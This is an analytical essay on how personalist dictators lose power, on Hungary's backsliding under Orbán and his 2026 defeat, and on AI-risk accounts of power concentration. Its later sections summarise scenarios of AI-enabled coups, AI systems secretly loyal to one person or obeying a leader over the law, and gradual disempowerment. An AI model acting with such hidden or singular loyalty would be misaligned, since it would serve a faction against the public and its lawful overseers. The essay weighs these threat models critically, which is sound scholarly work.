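An army strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove him. In 1958 the Iraqi monarchy mobilised troops to support the king of neighbouring Jordan, but the troops marched on Baghdad instead and killed the royal family. Rulers try to prevent this through what political scientists call coup-proofing, which may include promoting relatives, moving officers around so that none builds a following, or creating a second armed force to watch the first.

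Coup-proofing weakens an army in war, a problem Caitlin Talmadge examined in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). To fight a modern war, soldiers need realistic training, commanders chosen for skill, freedom to make decisions on the spot and honest communication between units. All of these would also help officers planning a coup. Talmadge found that rulers who fear coups tend to restrict all four, and that the same army can improve when the ruler eases the restrictions. Iraqi units fought much better in the last two years of the war with Iran, after Saddam had loosened his controls on some of them.

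Loyal but badly trained troops can still shoot unarmed people. Chin and colleagues argue that a ruler who fills his security forces with men who depend on him will face fewer uprisings and crush more of those that occur. People stay at home if they expect the police to fire or expect everyone else to stay at home. The political scientist Alexander Grundholm argues that personalist rulers are more likely to fall once protests begin. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a regime that seldom faces protests may still be in great danger when they occur.

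### The danger of naming an heir

Most rulers put off naming a successor. Naming one gives ambitious people a second man to work for, but until the ruler does, his supporters do not know who will protect them after he dies.

Choosing a successor can weaken a strongman's hold on power. Hosni Mubarak's apparent plan to hand power to his son Gamal angered much of Egypt's elite and may have made the generals more willing to abandon him in 2011. Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe in 2017 when he seemed to be clearing the way for his wife, Grace. Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev was more careful. In 2019, after 29 years in power, he gave the presidency to a loyal colleague, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, but stayed on as chairman of the Security Council. During protests in January 2022, Tokayev took that post too and had Nazarbayev's allies arrested. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that the rest of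 the elite rushed to declare its loyalty to Tokayev.

### Six endings

Defeat in war brought down Benito Mussolini in July 1943. Italy had lost its African colonies, Allied troops had landed in Sicily, and American bombers had hit Rome. On the night of 24 July, the Grand Council of Fascism, a body of party leaders he had not convened since 1939, voted to ask the king to take back command of the armed forces. The king dismissed Mussolini the next afternoon, and military police arrested him as he left. The large Fascist militia did nothing to defend him. The party leaders and the king had stopped obeying him because they wanted to get out of a lost war and save their own positions.

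Military defeat alone seldom ends a strongman's rule. Weeks found that personalist rulers were less likely than other leaders to lose office after a defeat. Mussolini was unusual among strongmen because the king could legally dismiss him. The king had appointed him in 1922, and the army had sworn its oath to the king. Saddam lost a war in 1991, but nobody in Iraq had the legal authority to dismiss him.

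The fall of Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines began as a dispute over succession. By the mid-1980s he was seriously ill. His defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, had hoped to succeed him but was losing influence to Marcos's wife, Imelda, and to General Fabian Ver, a relative who commanded the armed forces. Many career officers resented Ver for promoting loyalists over them. After Marcos claimed victory in a fraudulent election in February 1986, officers close to Enrile planned a coup, and Ver discovered it.

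Enrile and a senior general, Fidel Ramos, took refuge in two military camps in Manila with a few hundred men. Marcos could easily have defeated them on the first night. But the city's archbishop, Jaime Sin, asked people over the radio to protect the rebels, and huge crowds blocked the road. Marines in armoured vehicles refused to drive through them, and helicopter pilots sent against the rebels landed and joined them. The United States, Marcos's main foreign supporter, told him to go, and he left for Hawaii on 25 February. The officers rebelled because they had no future under his likely heirs. The marines and pilots disobeyed because they did not want to kill civilians for a ruler who would probably soon lose power.

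Augusto Pinochet, who had ruled Chile since the coup of 1973, lost the support of the junta, the senior officers who governed with him. The regime's constitution required a plebiscite in 1988 on whether he should have eight more years as president. On 5 October about 56% of voters said no. The government held back the results that night, but the head of the air force, Fernando Matthei, told reporters before the junta met that the "no" side seemed to have won. By Matthei's account, Pinochet then asked the junta for emergency powers, and it refused.

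The Chilean case fits Geddes's description of officers better than the usual picture of a strongman. Matthei and his colleagues commanded services that would outlast the regime, and the constitution offered the armed forces a safe way to leave power. Svolik lists the junta among the institutions that help a dictator's allies see what he is doing and notice when he breaks the rules. Pinochet handed over the presidency in 1990 and remained head of the army until 1998. Few personalist rulers leave power so comfortably, and he might not have done so if he had abolished the junta in the 1970s.

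In Bangladesh, a sudden mass protest ended the rule of Sheikh Hasina, who had been prime minister since 2009 and had jailed many opponents. Students began protesting in July 2024 against a quota that reserved 30% of government jobs for descendants of veterans of the 1971 independence war. Police shot an unarmed student, Abu Sayed, on camera, and the video spread across the country. On 21 July the Supreme Court cut the quota to 5%, which met most of the students' demand, but the protests grew. By then people had seen how many others were angry with the government, much as the officials in the example adapted from Kuran's work discover that they are not alone. In early August the protesters demanded that Hasina resign.

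The UN human rights office estimates that as many as 1,400 people died in the protests, most of them shot by the security forces. The deaths made many army officers uneasy, and retired generals publicly urged the army to hold back. On 4 August, the army chief, Waker-uz-Zaman, a relative of Hasina by marriage, decided with his officers that soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Crowds marched on the capital the next day, and Hasina flew to India. In November 2025, a court in Bangladesh sentenced her to death in her absence.

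Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania had lost control in much the same way in December 1989. He called a rally of about 100,000 people in Bucharest to condemn riots elsewhere. The crowd turned on him, and because so many people were in one place, they found out what they all thought. He promised higher salaries and then ordered the security forces to clear the square. Once protests had spread across the country, the army stopped using force.

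Bashar al-Asad's army collapsed in less than two weeks. He had survived an uprising in 2011 and a long civil war because his best units stayed loyal and because Russian aircraft, Iranian-backed militias and the Lebanese group Hezbollah did much of the fighting. By late 2024 Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. Rebels attacked on 27 November and took Aleppo within days. Asad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers on 4 December, but by 8 December he had fled to Moscow.

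In Syria it was mostly ordinary soldiers who stopped obeying. Many earned too little to live on, and their officers often took bribes to let them stay at home. When the soldiers saw that no foreign ally was coming, they took off their uniforms and left. The army was designed to keep one family in power, and it had little to offer them once that family looked likely to lose. The timing of such a collapse is hard to predict. Geddes and colleagues described Asad's regime as "falling as we write" in an article published in 2014, but it lasted another ten years.

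### Do such regimes unravel?

The six endings are easy to explain in hindsight, and anyone could choose six strongmen who died of natural causes. Since the Cold War, personalist rulers who were at least 65 and had already governed for twenty years ended up ruling for an average of 36 years. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also found that, of thirteen authoritarian leaders who extended their term limits between 1992 and 2009, twelve stayed for at least another decade, died in office or both. The best time to stop a ruler may be when he first tries to stay past his term limit. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research by Kristin McKie showing that about a third of leaders who reached the end of their final term between 1975 and 2018 tried to stay, and that about half of those failed.

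Not all personal regimes survive their founder. Francisco Franco ruled Spain from the civil war of the 1930s until he died in November 1975. He had chosen Prince Juan Carlos as his successor and expected him to preserve the system, but Spain held free elections within two years. When officers attempted a coup in 1981, Juan Carlos telephoned the regional commanders to say that he would resist it. Geddes quotes one of the plotters as saying, "The next time, cut the King's phone line!" Without those calls, many of the commanders would probably have gone along with the coup.

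In North Korea, Kim Il Sung spent about two decades preparing his son to take over. The regime survived his death in 1994, a famine soon afterwards and his son's death in 2011. Hafez al-Asad had less time to prepare Bashar after his eldest son died in a car crash, but he removed possible challengers, and Bashar stayed in power for 24 years. In all these cases the founder named an heir despite the risk. The difference was that the Kims and the Asads kept their security chiefs dependent on the family, while Juan Carlos had other people to turn to and a good reason to want a different kind of state.

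Every regime ends eventually, so the end of strongman regimes counts against them only if they collapse sooner or more violently than other autocracies would have in the same countries. Strongman regimes do end more violently, and they do not last as long as party regimes. But the fall of the leader and the fall of the regime are closely linked partly by definition, because if a regime consists of one man's circle, removing that circle counts as ending the regime.

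Strongmen may also be more common in states that were already fragile, which could make comparisons between regimes misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that any autocratic regime has a 12% chance of collapsing each year in a weak state and a 4% chance in a strong one, whoever is in charge. If 80% of personalist regimes but only 30% of party regimes are in weak states, their average yearly risks will be 10.4% and 6.4%. Personal rule would seem to make collapse much more likely, even though it had no effect on the risk.

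There is evidence that a coup attempt or civil conflict often comes before a dictator concentrates power. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, in *The Rush To Personalize*, study how dictators do this after surviving a coup attempt. *The onset of civil armed conflicts and personalization of power in dictatorships* (2026) argues that the outbreak of a civil conflict temporarily weakens other members of the elite, which lets the ruler take more control. A regime that has just had a failed coup or a rebellion might well have collapsed even if its ruler had not taken more power. Geddes and colleagues do not know whether democracy is rarer after personalist rule because of the conditions that produced the strongman, the damage he did, or the refusal of such men to negotiate.

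A fair test would compare regimes of the same age in countries that had similar incomes and similar histories of coups and civil war before the ruler became dominant. It would include regimes that are still in power, because leaving them out makes every kind of regime look shorter-lived. It would also measure personal power year by year, as Chin and colleagues do for security forces, instead of giving each regime a single label for its whole duration.

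Even then, the rulers who managed to gain control might differ from those who failed. Researchers would need cases where rulers gained control for reasons unrelated to how much danger the regime was in. Jones and Olken used the natural deaths of leaders to measure their effect on growth, and researchers could use the natural deaths of rulers' strongest rivals in a similar way. Some dictators gain control because a powerful general dies of a stroke, while others have to keep sharing power because their rival stays healthy. If the first group's regimes collapsed sooner, that would be good evidence that personal rule itself was the cause. There may be too few such deaths to give a clear answer.

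## How writers on AI risk describe democratic backsliding

Ferdinand Marcos and Sheikh Hasina both came to office by winning elections, but it took mass protests to remove them because by then people could no longer vote them out. Political scientists had described how voters lose that power well before anyone connected it with AI, and their work makes the AI accounts easier to judge.

### How elected leaders remove checks

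Executive aggrandisement, Bermeo's term for a leader lawfully weakening one check after another, usually occurs alongside what she calls strategic electoral manipulation. Long before polling day, the government keeps rivals off television, spends public money on its own campaign or rewrites the electoral rules, so observers who watch the count see nothing wrong. Each method helps the other. For example, a leader who has chosen the judges has little reason to fear a lawsuit over the electoral map.

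Bermeo thinks foreign pressure partly explains the change in methods. Other governments learned to punish coups and to send observers on election day, so ambitious leaders switched to methods that avoid both. Their opponents also struggle to agree on when to act, because no single law seems worth a general strike.

The most widely used figures on backsliding come from V-Dem, an institute at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate each country's elections, courts and media. At the end of 2024 it counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. It found 45 countries becoming more autocratic and 19 becoming more democratic. Twenty-seven of the 45 had been democracies when their decline began, and only nine of those were still democracies.

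That last figure makes backsliding look almost irreversible because it leaves out countries that have already stopped declining. V-Dem researchers led by Marina Nord looked at every such decline since 1900 and found that about half soon turned into a recovery, rising to 73% in the past thirty years. Some political scientists also distrust expert ratings, because experts who read gloomy news may give gloomy scores. Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked instead at things anyone can count, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in the past decade.

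### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 68% of the seats in Hungary's April 2010 election with about 53% of the party-list vote. Hungary's parliament has one chamber, and two-thirds of its members can amend the constitution, so Fidesz could change any rule without other parties' support if its members voted together.

Hungary's parliament changed how it nominated judges to the Constitutional Court, so that Fidesz no longer needed the opposition's agreement. When the court struck down a retroactive tax, parliament took away most of its power to review budget and tax laws, and later added four seats to the court. Parliament also cut the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which pushed out more than two hundred of the most senior ones. The European Union's highest court ruled against that law in 2012, but by then other judges had taken many of the senior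 posts.

A new media regulator consisted entirely of Fidesz nominees with nine-year terms. In 2018, owners friendly to the government gave more than 400 news outlets to a single foundation. Parliament had earlier cut its seats from 386 to 199, redrawn the districts and changed how seats were allocated, in ways that favoured the largest party. Fidesz alone wrote a new constitution that moved many subjects into "cardinal laws", which only a two-thirds majority can change. A successor with an ordinary majority would have had to govern under Orbán's rules and alongside the officials he had chosen.

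Nearly all of this was lawful at the time. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele called the result a "Frankenstate", because many of the rules had respectable precedents in other democracies and the harm came from combining them. By the end of the decade V-Dem no longer counted Hungary as a democracy.

Visegrad Insight's *Political Economy of Péter Magyar’s Victory* (2026) describes how Hungarian voters ended Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in power at the election of 12 April 2026, which Magyar's party, Tisza, won. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a fact sheet for democracy campaigners, gives Tisza 55.3% of the vote and 141 seats, and Orbán's party, Fidesz, 36.7% and 52 seats.

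| Election | Winner | Share of votes | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 55% | 71% |

If seats had been proportional to votes, Tisza would have won about 110, well short of the 133 needed to amend the constitution. It passed that threshold because of electoral rules that Orbán wrote to magnify his own victories, so his successor has the power to undo his work.

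*Breaking the Spell* credits Magyar's win over Orbán above all to local organising. Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages, some 2,500 local groups campaigned for him, and turnout reached 79%. Orbán's side used a lot of AI-made propaganda, but it failed to persuade, and Magyar mocked it in his own videos. Campaigners tend to attribute wins to campaigning, and several years of high prices and weak growth must have helped too. Magyar's past as a Fidesz insider also helped, because disillusioned supporters of the party could vote for him without feeling that they had changed sides.

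In the toy model of blame and removal, Orbán had greatly lowered the chance of removal, but not to zero. He had never cancelled an election or jailed his main opponent. When Hungarian prosecutors asked the European Parliament to lift Magyar's immunity as a member, it refused. A leader with no such body above him might have faced fewer obstacles. Jutarnji list's *Orban se nakon sloma vratio u velikom stilu* (2026) reports that Fidesz re-elected Orbán as its leader in June, although some former loyalists had pressed him to leave politics.

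Magyar has the same sort of majority that Orbán had in 2010, and he has used it quickly. Heitzer (2026) reports in *Ungarn* that by his hundredth day Magyar was dismantling the old system with its own tools and had driven Orbán's appointees from office, including the state president. His government has also reshaped the Constitutional Court, the judiciary and the cardinal laws. Someone who looked only at these methods might think that executive aggrandisement had begun again.

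Magyar's supporters would answer that nobody can restore independent courts while leaving Orbán's judges in place. That is reasonable, but Orbán also said in 2010 that he was clearing out the remains of a bad system, so a better test than motive is whether the changes make Magyar himself easier to remove. The government has promised to let citizens help draft a new constitution and vote on it in a referendum, but it has not yet given up the electoral rules that turned 55% of the vote into 71% of the seats. In *Hungary After Orbán*, de Kergolay similarly argues that the new government will have succeeded if it builds a political system that no leader can capture again.

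### Doing without human helpers

Orbán needed deputies to vote for his laws, lawyers to draft them, businessmen to buy the newspapers, and officials to keep working. Any of them could have refused, and one insider who left eventually beat him. The best-known account of AI and power grabs is about what happens when a leader no longer needs such people.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a small group, or even one person, could seize a state by using AI to do work that would otherwise need many human supporters. They think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are most likely to stage such a coup, and that three risk factors make one easier.

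Singular loyalty means an AI system openly obeys one person instead of the law or an institution. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd, as the marines did in Manila, but a robot built to follow the president's orders would not refuse. Secret loyalty means a system appears neutral but covertly serves one person or group. Exclusive access means only a few people can use the most capable AI for strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking, so nobody else can match them.

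Davidson and his co-authors expect pressure to make AI follow the law, especially in armies, and do not assume it will be slavishly loyal by default. In one of their examples of how this could fail, a military facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict. In another, a popular president announces that AI throughout the executive branch will put his directives first, with minimal checks for legality. Officials resign and the press objects, but he goes ahead, and the courts let him.

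That president is already far into executive aggrandisement, and AI lets him complete it. Forethought argues that loyal AI in government could help a leader watch, censor and target his opponents, which could end in an executive coup. It adds that exclusive access to AI could speed up ordinary backsliding by giving him excellent political advice and finding weak points in constitutional safeguards. *AI-enabled power grabs*, a shorter guide from 80,000 Hours, calls this "autocratisation" and notes that the leader might be elected or unelected at the start.

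The argument is convincing about a state that has already replaced its soldiers and officials with AI, but less convincing about how a leader would get there. Until the loyal systems are in place, he depends on people to order, build, test and install them, and many of them would understand what they were helping to do. Hungary's experience suggests that he would capture the courts first, so that his own judges would hear any lawsuit to stop the installation.

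It also requires very advanced technology. Davidson and his co-authors have in mind AI that beats top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, along with robots that can do physical work. In April 2025 they wrote that all three risk factors depended on AI far more advanced than any then available. The gap has since narrowed in some fields, as the cryptography findings of December 2026 show, but no army has replaced its soldiers with robots.

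### A president who can direct every official

Rozenshtein says today's AI tools, or those of the next few years, are enough to transform the US presidency, and that existing law would mostly allow it. He describes four ways this could happen, apart from the emergency powers that an AI attack might trigger.

One is what he calls perfect enforcement. The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, far too many for any government to enforce in full. Prosecutors and police have to choose which violations to pursue, which leaves room for mercy and common sense. AI could remove the need to choose. In his example, a president orders a single system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and issues an enforcement action against each person. The president could argue that this is just a thorough way to meet the constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws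 be faithfully executed".

Complete enforcement would also make laws harsher than Congress intended. Suppose Congress sets a $500 fine for an offence that the authorities detect one time in fifty. Offenders then pay an average of $10 per offence. If AI detects every offence, they pay $500 each time, even though the law hasn't changed.

A government that used AI to flag millions of offenders would still need officers to arrest them, judges to hear their cases and somewhere to hold them. An aspiring strongman might not want to enforce every law anyway. If AI can find some offence in nearly everyone's records, he gains more by choosing whom to prosecute. He could corruptly single out journalists and opposition donors and still bring a legally sound case against each of them.

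Rozenshtein also fears information dominance. The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, does not restrict what the government itself says. The government has never been able to say much to each citizen, because messages take money and staff time. Rozenshtein imagines a presidential scandal in 2027 in which an AI system sends a worried parent in Ohio false crime statistics and a warning that the investigation threatens police funding, while her neighbour, a law student, reads about partisan witch hunts. The system also gets social media companies to bury news of the hearings.

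The law allows officials less than that scenario requires. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech, though it can be hard to prove that a friendly request was a threat. It is also unclear how well such messages would work. Orbán had AI propaganda and most of Hungary's media, and he lost by almost nineteen points. That propaganda may have been unpersuasive because it was cruder than what Rozenshtein imagines, so Hungary is only weak evidence about better systems.

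His third worry is national security. He borrows the law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for an AI system that even its designers cannot fully explain, used in a secret programme. To oversee the executive, Congress has to ask it for information, and officials may not have that information about such systems.

The last mechanism concerns control of the bureaucracy and builds on the unitary executive doctrine. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, and supporters of the doctrine conclude that he must be able to direct, and if necessary dismiss, everyone who uses that power on his behalf. They add that officials he cannot dismiss answer to nobody the voters chose. Opponents reply that Congress creates the agencies and can protect some officials from dismissal, so that a bank regulator, for example, can examine a bank owned by the president's friends without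 fear that he will fire her.

For most of the past century the courts took a middle position. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, from being fired without cause, and many other commissions have relied on that ruling. In *Seila Law* (2020) the Court refused to extend it to an agency with a single head. In 2025 President Trump dismissed an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without giving any of the reasons the law requires. The Court let him keep her out of office while it considered the case, and in December 2025 it heard arguments on whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*.

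But the right to dismiss people is a clumsy way to control them. The federal government has about two million civilian employees, and a president cannot know what most of them are doing. Rozenshtein learned as a junior lawyer at the Justice Department that the bureaucracy is nearly ungovernable, because information sits in separate offices and civil servants have a lot of freedom in practice. He thinks AI could change that by acting as the president's proxy throughout the executive branch. A system that drafts or reviews every permit and grant could apply the president's preferences even to those he never hears about.

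This would give Hamilton the unity he wanted and make it much clearer whom to blame for a bad decision. It would also remove a check that nobody designed. A civil servant who thinks an order is illegal can ask for it in writing, work slowly or call a reporter, and presidents of every kind have complained about all three. Some of that resistance defeats policies people voted for, but a country without it has to rely more on courts and elections to stop a president who goes too far.

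### Losing influence without a plot

In each of these accounts, someone wants more power. The 80,000 Hours guide adds two processes that could concentrate power even if nobody stages a coup. Hadshar, who also worked on the Forethought paper, wrote the guide.

The guide's economic argument is that governments would have less reason to treat their citizens well if AI companies supplied most of their revenue. Even a selfish government has some reason to do so now, because healthy, educated people do more work and pay more tax, and contented people are less likely to rebel. Wealth would also move from workers to those who own the machines. Anyone planning something on a large scale has had to persuade many people that it was at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million.

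Hadshar calls the other process epistemic interference, meaning damage to people's ability to find out what is happening and act together in their own interest. It can be deliberate, as when a company shapes the advice its AI gives to ministers, or it can come from events moving too fast for anyone to follow. The processes reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, and a public that cannot tell what is happening will not organise against it. In a podcast interview with Qureshi, Hadshar warned that gradual changes could give a small elite control over the world's political and economic decisions, and that elections could continue but no longer matter much.

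Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) go further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describing how the public could lose influence without any elite planning it. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed people to run them. As AI becomes cheaper and better at more tasks, managers and ministers come under pressure to use it, and those who refuse lose out to those who don't. A finance ministry funded by taxes on AI profits gives less attention to schools. Companies use their growing wealth to change laws that might have restrained them. Each step looks sensible to the person taking it, but the public ends up with little influence and may be unable to get it back.

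Some writers on AI risk argue that even the rich and powerful could lose control, because they would have to hand decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals. Power would then not pass to a strongman, though a strongman might find it easy to rule a public without economic leverage.

No country has yet relied mainly on AI revenue, but some have relied on oil. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and suggested that a government with oil money can buy off its people and has less need to tax them. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more autocratic. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, remained one. That is somewhat reassuring, since many countries would enter an AI economy with working elections.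 But Norwegians kept their jobs after oil was found, whereas AI could replace workers.

### How the accounts compare

| Account | Who gains power? | Must someone intend it? | How capable must AI be? | What is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bermeo | An elected leader | Yes | No AI needed | Many real cases |
| Rozenshtein | The US president | Someone must choose to use the tools | About as capable as now | Existing law and government systems |
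| Forethought | A head of state, officer or AI company chief | Yes | Better than top experts in key fields | Reasoning, past coups and laboratory tests of models that hide their aims |
| 80,000 Hours | Whoever controls the best AI | Not always | Able to replace a large share of workers | Reasoning and economic history |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Possibly no human being | No | More competitive than people at almost everything | Reasoning about incentives |

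The accounts that predict the largest changes have the least direct evidence because they concern technology that does not exist yet. Hungary is not evidence for AI-enabled coups, since Orbán did not need AI to weaken the courts and the media, and he lost his last campaign despite its AI propaganda. Hungary does show that a leader can weaken democracy considerably by lawful means, and AI would make several of the things he did easier.

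The accounts also differ on what to watch for. Davidson and his co-authors give reason to watch whose orders military AI obeys, while Kulveit and colleagues give reason to watch how much of the government's revenue still comes from people's wages. On the second account, a country could be in serious trouble even if its president were entirely honest.

### A 23% estimate

Few of these writers estimate how likely the danger is, but *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. Forethought's newsletter also carried the November post, which is by a pseudonymous writer.

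The 23% figure assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. A reader who doubts either assumption would give this outcome a lower overall probability. For example, someone who thought superintelligence had an 80% chance of arriving, and that researchers would then have a 50% chance of solving alignment, would put it at about 9% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23). The rest of the probability still includes bad outcomes, such as those in which nobody controls the AI.

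Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes that nonplus considers are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes led by AI company chiefs come to only about 8%, mainly because the company's home government could notice the danger and is strong enough to intervene.

These are one person's judgements. The post gives wide ranges and states that they mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Such a model can make someone's opinions consistent without making them right, and small changes in the inputs can matter a lot. If a route to power has four steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the whole route has a 24% chance. At 60% a step the chance is 13%, and at 80% it is 41%. Few people could confidently choose between 60%, 70% and 80% for a step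 that nobody has ever taken.

Still, the ranking of the routes may be more useful than the total. It points towards people who already hold office, which agrees with Bermeo's finding about elected leaders. The outcome is also far more extreme than ordinary backsliding, so even Orbán's Hungary at its worst would not have come close to counting as an example of it.

### Reasons to doubt these accounts

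80,000 Hours acknowledges that coups in mature democracies are almost unknown. The political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. That record is a good reason to doubt that a rich democracy will fall soon.

How far the record of rich democracies applies to AI depends on why they have been safe. If they are safe because too many people would refuse to help a coup, AI that replaces those people would weaken the protection. If they are safe because their citizens and leaders do not want a dictatorship, AI makes less difference. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. Rich democracies have also resisted coups much better than backsliding. Hungary was richer in 2010 than Argentina had been in 1975, and it lost its standing as a democracy without a coup.

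Another objection is that rival AI companies check one another. Cotra (2026) writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the top few companies have been within a few months of each other in ability and that customers can switch easily between their products. On this argument, no one company could use its AI against the rest of the country while two others could offer the government something nearly as good.

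Cotra does not expect this balance to be safe if AI begins to improve itself very quickly. A three-month lead means little at the usual pace, but if progress became ten times as fast, it would amount to two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Rivalry between companies also does not restrain a president who can give orders to all of them, and it would disappear if a government merged them into one project.

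80,000 Hours suggests several ways AI might spread widely instead of staying with a few. Improvements might come less from hugely expensive training and more from letting a model work longer on each problem, which many firms could afford. Competition might keep giving ordinary customers better models. AI could also make governments more transparent or help them find out what citizens want. A journalist with a good model could read ten thousand public contracts in an afternoon and find the ones that went to the prime minister's friends.

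Equal access to a model doesn't give people equal power, though the objection that relies on it seems the most hopeful. A citizen who uses the same AI as the tax office still lacks the tax office's records and its right to seize bank accounts. The government can also run a million copies while she runs one. Wide access would help most where people can publish what they find or take it to a judge who is free to rule against the government.

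Finally, elections still work. In November 2026 the US president's party lost the midterm elections, a year after Rozenshtein had said that the tools for information dominance already existed. Either nobody used them on the scale he described or they did not work well enough to prevent the loss. Together with Hungary, the result is strong evidence against any claim that AI has already taken the decision away from voters.

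It is weaker evidence against claims about the future, because most of the systems these writers fear are not yet in place. Elections could also keep changing who sits in Congress but matter less, as Hadshar fears, if the winners cannot find out what the executive's AI systems are doing. The new Congress can test this soon after it meets in January by asking the executive about those systems.

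## Whether AI would remove the weaknesses that ended earlier strongmen

A leader who no longer has to worry about Congress or the voters can still lose power, as Mussolini, Marcos and Asad did. Mass protests, soldiers who refuse to shoot, plots by generals and failing wars can all bring down a ruler, and every ruler eventually dies. Some writers on AI think it could remove most of these dangers. Researchers have tested only a few of their claims, mostly in China and mostly about ordinary citizens, who are not the people most likely to overthrow a dictator.

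### Citizens who organise

The best-known evidence that AI helps an autocrat comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which matched Chinese police forces' purchases of facial-recognition AI with reports of local unrest. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

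Police bought more AI after unrest, so the places with the most AI would also be the ones with the most unrest, and a simple comparison would be misleading. Beraja and his colleagues therefore used the weather. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, local weather affects whether a protest happens in a particular place, regardless of what the police there have bought. The researchers tested whether protest-friendly weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

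An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and by about half where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference. Nor did AI bought by other government agencies, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run places buying more technology. The basic estimate for AI without cameras is statistically rather weak, though firmer in some other versions of the analysis. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

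*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) compared Chinese counties that received earlier surveillance systems at different times and found that the systems affected even people who never protested. The first phase of the Golden Shield Project linked police databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop him from travelling. Counties with a completed system spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security than they otherwise would have. A later phase added street cameras, and the number of political prisoners in the pilot counties almost doubled. Spending on welfare and farming grew more slowly where the government had better surveillance.

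Xu argues that a ruler who can't tell his determined opponents from the mildly unhappy has to use public services to keep everyone content. Once he can identify the determined ones, jailing them is cheaper.

By 2017, however, the pilot counties had no more political prisoners than the others. The police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or people may have learned to hide from the cameras. Xu could not tell which, and the difference matters because surveillance would have succeeded in the first case but stopped working in the second. Newer work gives some support to the idea that the effect of surveillance wears off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes Chinese citizens more obedient in everyday life, but the effect fades as they get used to it and reconsider the risk of disobeying. Nandong, in *State surveillance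 and collective dissent*, uses a theoretical model to show that surveillance can even encourage dissent by giving citizens something to coordinate around.

Finding dissidents in a whole population is also hard because they are rare, so even an accurate system can flag far more innocent people than real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, consider a system that is 99% accurate in a country where one person in 10,000 is a real threat to the regime. Among a million people, it would catch 99 of the 100 real threats and also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police could ignore most of the alarms, which would make the system much less useful, or they could harass about a hundred innocent people for every real opponent and turn some of them into opponents. A less sensitive system would flag fewer innocent people but miss more threats.

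Anastasopoulos and Lian think no amount of computing power can change this, which seems too strong. Suppose a second, equally accurate check went over everyone the first had flagged. If its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would leave about 98 real threats and only 100 innocent people flagged. AI could do that second check cheaply. The mistakes would not be independent, because both checks would draw on many of the same records, but the regime would still be much better off than with one check. Some rulers also don't mind jailing innocent people.

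People's ability to adapt is a bigger problem for the regime. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' COVID health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. That November, people in several Chinese cities protested against the lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. On 7 December the government dropped many of its restrictions. It also detained some protesters and stayed in power. Surveillance that could pick out individuals had not stopped large numbers of people with the same complaint from protesting.

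AI does seem to make local unrest rarer, and that could matter more than it appears from the numbers. In the example of the ten officials adapted from Kuran's work, open dissent depended on one critic who would speak regardless of what the others did. If the police remove him early, the other nine may never learn that they agree.

### Soldiers and officials who refuse

*How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, reports that by 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had almost 100,000 employees and between 500,000 and two million informants in a country of about 16 million. Between one person in 27 and one in eight therefore worked or informed for it. All those people cost money, and any of them could do the job badly. They did not save the regime, which lost control of its border in November 1989.

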